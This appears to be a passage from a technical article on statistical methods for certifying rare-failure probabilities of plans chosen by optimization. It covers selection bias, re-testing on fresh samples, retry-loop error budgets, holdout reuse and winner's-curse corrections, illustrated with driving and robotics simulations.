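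The search can overfit a shared set of circumstances. Suppose a plan has ten safety margins, each guarding against a different disturbance, and usefulness rises as any margin shrinks. With a shared set of a million circumstances, the search can shrink each margin until it only just covers the worst disturbance in the set. The estimated harm probability is then zero. But a new circumstance has a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of containing a worse disturbance of any given kind, so the plan's true harm probability averages about ten in a million. With 100 margins, it would average about 100 in a million. Testing the plan on a new set of a million circumstances would usually reveal the problem.

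Buckingham and colleagues' methods combine the two approaches by drawing a new set at each step and keeping it fixed while comparing designs within that step. This keeps comparisons steady and limits how long the search can exploit any one set. It seems a sensible default for other searches too.

### Refitting, step sizes and logs

Refitting the proposal takes samples, so an engineer needs to know how far a plan can move before the proposal needs refitting. Suppose the proposal is a normal distribution with the right width, but its centre is off by d standard deviations in a direction that does not affect whether harm occurs. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy rises by a factor of about exp(d²), which is 2.7 for one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three. Refitting whenever the most probable failure has moved by about one standard deviation keeps the number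 of extra draws modest. The engineer should fit the proposal on one batch of draws and estimate the harm on another. The mixture should also keep the failure points found for earlier plans.

The same distance can cap each move. Lam and Meesena set the first step to between 1/(20L) and 1/(2L), where L is an upper bound on how sharply the slope changes among plans whose objective is at most twice the starting plan's. In the two-quantity example, this rule allows steps about 1,500 times larger from the safe start than from the unsafe one. Penalising the logarithm of the harm probability, as both topology studies do, also prevents enormous slopes. But the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, and an estimate of zero has no logarithm.

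A log should record every query, including those for plans that the search rejected, with the plan, its estimate, the proposal, the random seed and any harmful circumstances. The log makes it possible to correct for the number of tests when nobody knows in advance how long the search will run. The engineer can give the k-th test an allowed error of

0.05/(k(k + 1))

These allowances never add up to more than 5%. The search must fix each plan before drawing the samples that test it, so this method does not work with a shared set of samples. With plain simulation, a limit of one in a million and no harms allowed, the first test takes 3.7 million runs and the thousandth takes 16.8 million. A thousand tests take 14.8 billion runs, compared with 9.9 billion for a list of a thousand plans chosen beforehand.

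Testing later plans on logged failures also takes little compute. If a plan has a low estimate but causes harm in a circumstance from an earlier plan's sample, the engineer can check whether the current proposal ever draws such circumstances. In the two-region example, one logged camera collision would be enough to prompt that check.

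## Re-estimating the chosen plan on fresh samples

When a search ends, the engineer has one plan and an estimate of its harm probability that is probably too low because of selection. The simplest remedy is to replace that estimate with one made from *fresh samples*, meaning samples drawn after the choice, which did not influence it.

### Why fresh samples remove selection bias

Let D stand for everything that influenced the choice, a* for the chosen plan and p̂′ for the new estimate. For any given D, a* is a single fixed plan, so an estimator that is unbiased for every fixed plan satisfies

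E[p̂′(a*) | D] = p(a*)

This holds however the plan was chosen. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in *Inference conditional on selection* that it holds even after an informal exploration that nobody recorded. Re-testing also takes fewer runs, because it needs only a bound that holds for a single fixed decision, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from the much stronger bound that holds for every decision at once. With plain simulation and a limit of one in a million, a re-test needs 3.0 million runs without a harm for one plan, instead of 9.9 million for each of a thousand plans.

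The argument has three conditions. The samples must be new, so the engineer can't reuse random seeds from the search. The engineer must fix the test beforehand, including the number of samples and the result that counts as a pass. And the search must not use the result, because a search that continues after a failed test also selects plans by their test results.

In the example with s = 1 and a thousand plans that are each ten times over the limit, about 36 pass the first test. Their first estimates average 0.7 in a million, while fresh estimates average the true value, 10 in a million. Each of the 36 has a 3.6% chance of passing a second, equally accurate test, so about 1.3 pass both.

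Averaging the old and new estimates would bring back half of the bias and raise the chance of a second false pass from 3.6% to about 6%.

### When the second test repeats the error

Fresh samples do not change the estimator. In the two-region example, with a risk limit of 0.5 in a million, the bad plan passes again about 90% of the time when it is tested on 1,000 draws from the same proposal with new seeds, and it has a 37% chance of passing ten such tests in a row. The fresh estimates are still unbiased, but most of them are too low.

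Fitted models have the same problem, even with unlimited data. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks at 90% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits most of the range well, but it predicts that the maximum dose is best, with 95% of the peak benefit. If an analyst splits the data, chooses the dose with a line fitted to one half and evaluates it with a line fitted to the other, the two lines are the same, so the evaluation repeats the error.

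In the thousand-plan example, the benefit of the second test depends on how much error the two tests share. If half of the variance of sZ is common to both tests, about 8 of the 36 plans pass the second test. If three quarters is common, about 15 pass, and if all of it is common, all 36 pass. Parulekar and Liu's language-model tests were close to the last case.

### Choosing a different second test

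Plain simulation is the safest choice when the engineer has enough computing time, because it doesn't rely on a proposal or score function that could cause it to miss a failure region. Testing one plan this way takes far less computing time than testing a whole list. To show with 95% confidence that a plan's harm probability is below 0.5 in a million, the engineer needs 6.0 million runs without a harm. The two-region plan would pass this test about once in 400 attempts. At one second per run, the test takes 69 days on one processor or 17 hours on a hundred.

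If that takes too much computation, the second test should use different information. If the first proposal came from a list of traffic hazards, the second could come from a list of components, with each one made to fail in turn. If the first test used splitting with the distance to other vehicles as its score, the second could use a score based on sensor errors. If the search relied on a fitted approximation of the simulator, the re-test has to run the simulator itself.

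A new proposal distribution of the same type may miss the same harmful inputs as the first. In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues warn that the common method of tilting the input distribution is ineffective when the harmful inputs form separate regions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) offers another way to look for such regions. It trains a normalizing flow, an invertible map between simulation outcomes and a simple distribution, and samples in the simple space, which makes the initial exploration of outcomes more balanced.

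The engineer can check whether two tests miss different failures by planting known failures in a set of plans. Suppose each test misses 10 of 50 planted failures. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about two of the same failures. If both miss nine of the same failures, the second test adds little, however accurate it is on average. The second test is also more useful if the optimizer has no access to its design.

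### Find, target and certify

The assurance company DNV describes a test that it would be natural to run on a chosen plan. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* divides it into three stages, and the details come from the paper by Dietrich and colleagues:

1. **Find.** A Gaussian process learns where the boundary between safe and failing conditions lies. It usually picks the next simulation near that boundary, where its prediction is most uncertain, but sometimes picks one at random. The engineer then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures.
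2. **Target.** Part of the next sample comes from inside that shape, and the rest comes from normal operating conditions.
3. **Certify.** The engineer weights the failures in this sample and calculates an upper confidence bound.

The samples that locate the failures don't count towards the bound, so an error in the first stage loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

Dietrich and colleagues tested this on an adaptive cruise control system. They used a set of starting conditions that were safe in a simplified model, where the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the test it braked at only 3, and 0.845% of starts in that set ended in a collision. As the sample grew, the bound approached this figure much faster than a bound from plain simulation.

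In their quadrotor test, with 12 state variables, the learned shape missed some of the failures. They drew only 15% of the sample from it and 85% from normal conditions. With a million draws and a confidence level of 99.9999%, the bound was still slightly lower than the one from plain simulation.

Both systems failed in around one case in a hundred, and the advantage disappears at one in a million. With the quadrotor settings, the bound could not fall below 40 in a million even if none of the million draws failed. Reaching one in a million would take about 40 million draws without a failure, while plain simulation would need 13.8 million at the same confidence. The betting bound would cut the 40 million to about 16 million, still more than plain simulation needs. The obstacle is the high cap on the mixture's weights, about 1.18.

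DNV adds that any such certificate assumes that the simulator resembles the real system and that the engineer has described normal conditions correctly.

### The retry loop

When a plan fails its re-test, the engineer usually searches for a replacement and tests that on fresh samples too. Each estimate is unbiased, but the loop stops at the first pass. If a dangerous plan has a 3.6% chance of falsely passing, the chance that at least one of 28 such plans passes is about 64%. If the search produces only dangerous plans, the loop will eventually accept one.

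The risk of ending on a dangerous plan depends on how often the search finds a safe one. Suppose safe plans have a harm probability of 1 in 10 million, so they nearly always pass, and dangerous ones are ten times over the limit. If half of the plans that reach the re-test are safe, the loop ends on a dangerous plan 3.5% of the time. That rises to 24% if one in ten is safe, and to 78% if one in a hundred is.

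So the engineer needs an error budget for the whole loop. The simplest way is to fix the maximum number of tries and divide the allowed error among them. With plain simulation and a limit of one in a million, passing takes 3.0 million harm-free runs if only one try is allowed, 4.6 million per try if five are allowed, and 6.3 million per try if 28 are allowed. Without this correction, 28 tries of plans just over the limit would have a 76% chance of producing at least one pass.

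With noisy estimates, the correction makes the cut-off stricter. In the example with s = 1, the cut-off has to drop from 1 in a million to about 1 in 3 million to keep the chance of a false pass over 28 tries to 5%. Making the second test more accurate works better. With s = 0.5, which takes about six times as many samples, the chance of a false pass over 28 tries is about 1 in 5,000 at the original cut-off.

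Failed tests of the same plan, including any that the engineer dismisses as flukes, count as tries as well.

Even with a correct budget, the search can learn to favor plans whose problems the second test misses. If plans with camera problems pass and plans with braking problems fail, a search that learns from the results will move towards plans with camera problems. New seeds don't prevent this, so the engineer should either keep a third method in reserve or finish with plain simulation.

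### Reusing one test set

Fresh samples are sometimes scarce, for example when they come from recorded traffic. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how to use one test set, or *holdout*, repeatedly. It illustrates the danger of reuse with data that had 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time. An analyst used the holdout to check which attributes seemed to predict the label, built a classifier from 500 of them, and measured its accuracy on the same holdout at over 63%.

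One of their remedies, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of disagreements. In the experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy.

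Thresholdout is impractical for tiny probabilities. The number of samples it requires grows as 1/τ², where τ is the absolute error allowed, and for an error of one in a million that factor alone is a trillion. For a thousand queries and one permitted disagreement, the constants in the theorem bring the total to about 17 quadrillion samples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their own experiment. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples to about 1.7 million if a single proposal served every plan and no weighted result could exceed 10 in a million, but the engineer would have to know that cap for all the plans in advance.

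Their other remedy, SparseValidate, returns only pass or fail, which suits the retry loop well. If the loop stops at the first pass, the search has received only "fail" before each try, so its tenth plan would be the same for any test set on which the first nine failed. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most the sum of each plan's separate chance, as with fresh samples. All 28 plans in the earlier loop can share one set of 6.3 million circumstances.

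More detailed answers require more test runs. Dwork and colleagues prove that the chance of error grows at most in proportion to the number of different answer sequences the search could have received. If each rejection comes with a harm count that can take one of ten values, five rejections allow 100,000 sequences, and the harm-free test needs another 11.5 million runs to compensate. Giving the search the harmful circumstances themselves allows so many sequences that the guarantee becomes worthless.

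In a simulator, sharing a test set saves very little, because drawing new circumstances usually costs almost nothing compared with running the plans.

### Correcting the estimate without new samples

Statisticians have also developed ways to correct the winner's estimate using only the original data. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) derive the distribution of the winning estimate given that it won. If the errors are normal, this is a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's estimate. Their corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of that distribution.

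They applied this to a trial of job training at 13 American sites. One site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a programme modelled on it at 12 other sites produced no gain. In simulations based on the trial, the estimate for the top-ranked site was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. But the correction hardly changed the estimate for the real top site, because it was so far ahead of the others, so luck in the selection could not explain why the programme failed to replicate.

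The method can be adapted to a risk limit. Suppose a plan was the most useful one to pass, the plans' errors are independent, and s is known. Then selection only restricts the plan's estimate to values up to the limit r, and the chance of an estimate as low as the observed p̂ is

Φ((ln(p̂/p) + s²/2)/s) / Φ((ln(r/p) + s²/2)/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this to 0.5 and solving for p gives the corrected estimate, and setting it to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound. The table uses s = 1 and a limit of one in a million.

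| Winner's estimate (per million) | 95% upper bound ignoring selection | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 71 |
| 0.9 | 7.7 | 960 | No bound below certainty |

The correction is small when the estimate is far below the limit but useless when it is just under, because almost any dangerous plan that passed would have passed narrowly. A fresh estimate of the same accuracy doesn't need this correction, and its upper bound is always about 8.5 times the estimate.

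Andrews and colleagues had the same problem when they chose neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility. Their conditional intervals were 21.5 percentile points wide on average, compared with 1.1 for ordinary intervals. They therefore recommend a hybrid method, which limits the width by adding a bound that holds for all the options at once. Its intervals averaged 3.6 points, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the options that might have won.

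Neufeld and colleagues think this average is the wrong goal. They simulated a contest between one good candidate and several worthless ones, using 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worthless candidate had won. The goal of *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) is also to provide guarantees for the winners actually selected. Fresh samples meet this standard automatically. It seems the better standard for a single decision about a dangerous plan, because an error matters most when the wrong plan has won.

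Another difficulty is the assumption of normal errors. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method needs this assumption, and also needs the covariance of the errors to be known or estimable. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a version that suits counts of harms. Here, a plan's p-value is the probability that a plan exactly at the limit would have as few harms or fewer. The plan with the lowest p-value passes at the 5% level if that value is less than 5% of the runner-up's. With 10 million plain runs per plan and a limit of one in a million, a winner with no harms passes if the runner-up has two or more. If two plans both have no harms, neither passes, however many runs they had.

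None of these corrections helps when the samples miss a failure region. In the typical run of the two-region example, the sampling error looks tiny, so these corrections, like shrinkage, barely change the estimate.

### Dividing the samples

Runs used for a re-test can't be used for the search. When Andrews and colleagues simulated using half of the job-training data to choose a site and half to evaluate it, the chosen site's average benefit fell by over 25%. The tradeoff is different for harm estimates, because screening covers many plans and the re-test covers few.

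Suppose a list contains a thousand dangerous plans, each with a harm probability ten times the limit of one in a million, and a hundred less useful plans, each with a harm probability of one in 10 million. The engineer screens every plan with the same number of plain runs and drops those that cause any harm. She then tests the remaining plans on fresh runs, starting with the most useful, until one passes. To keep the total error at 5% across the list, a plan passes only if it causes at most three harms in 16.9 million runs. Rejecting a dangerous plan takes only about 400,000 runs, because it usually causes its fourth harm by around then.

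| Screening runs per plan | Dangerous plans left | Screening (million runs) | Re-testing (million runs) | Total (million runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 418 | 418 |
| 50,000 | 607 | 55 | 261 | 316 |
| 130,000 | 273 | 143 | 127 | 270 |
| 300,000 | 50 | 330 | 38 | 368 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1,100 | 18 | 1,118 |

With a budget of 300 million runs, the engineer should therefore expect to use roughly half on screening. The best point to stop screening is when about a quarter of the dangerous plans are left. One more screening run per plan adds 1,100 runs and saves an average of four re-testing runs for each dangerous plan left, so it reduces the total only while more than 275 dangerous plans remain. If the engineer stops screening each plan at its first harm, the total falls to about 160 million runs.

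Better screening doesn't reduce the 16.9 million runs needed to check the chosen plan. The engineer should reserve those runs before the search begins, because otherwise the search could use up the budget and leave too few runs to check the plan.
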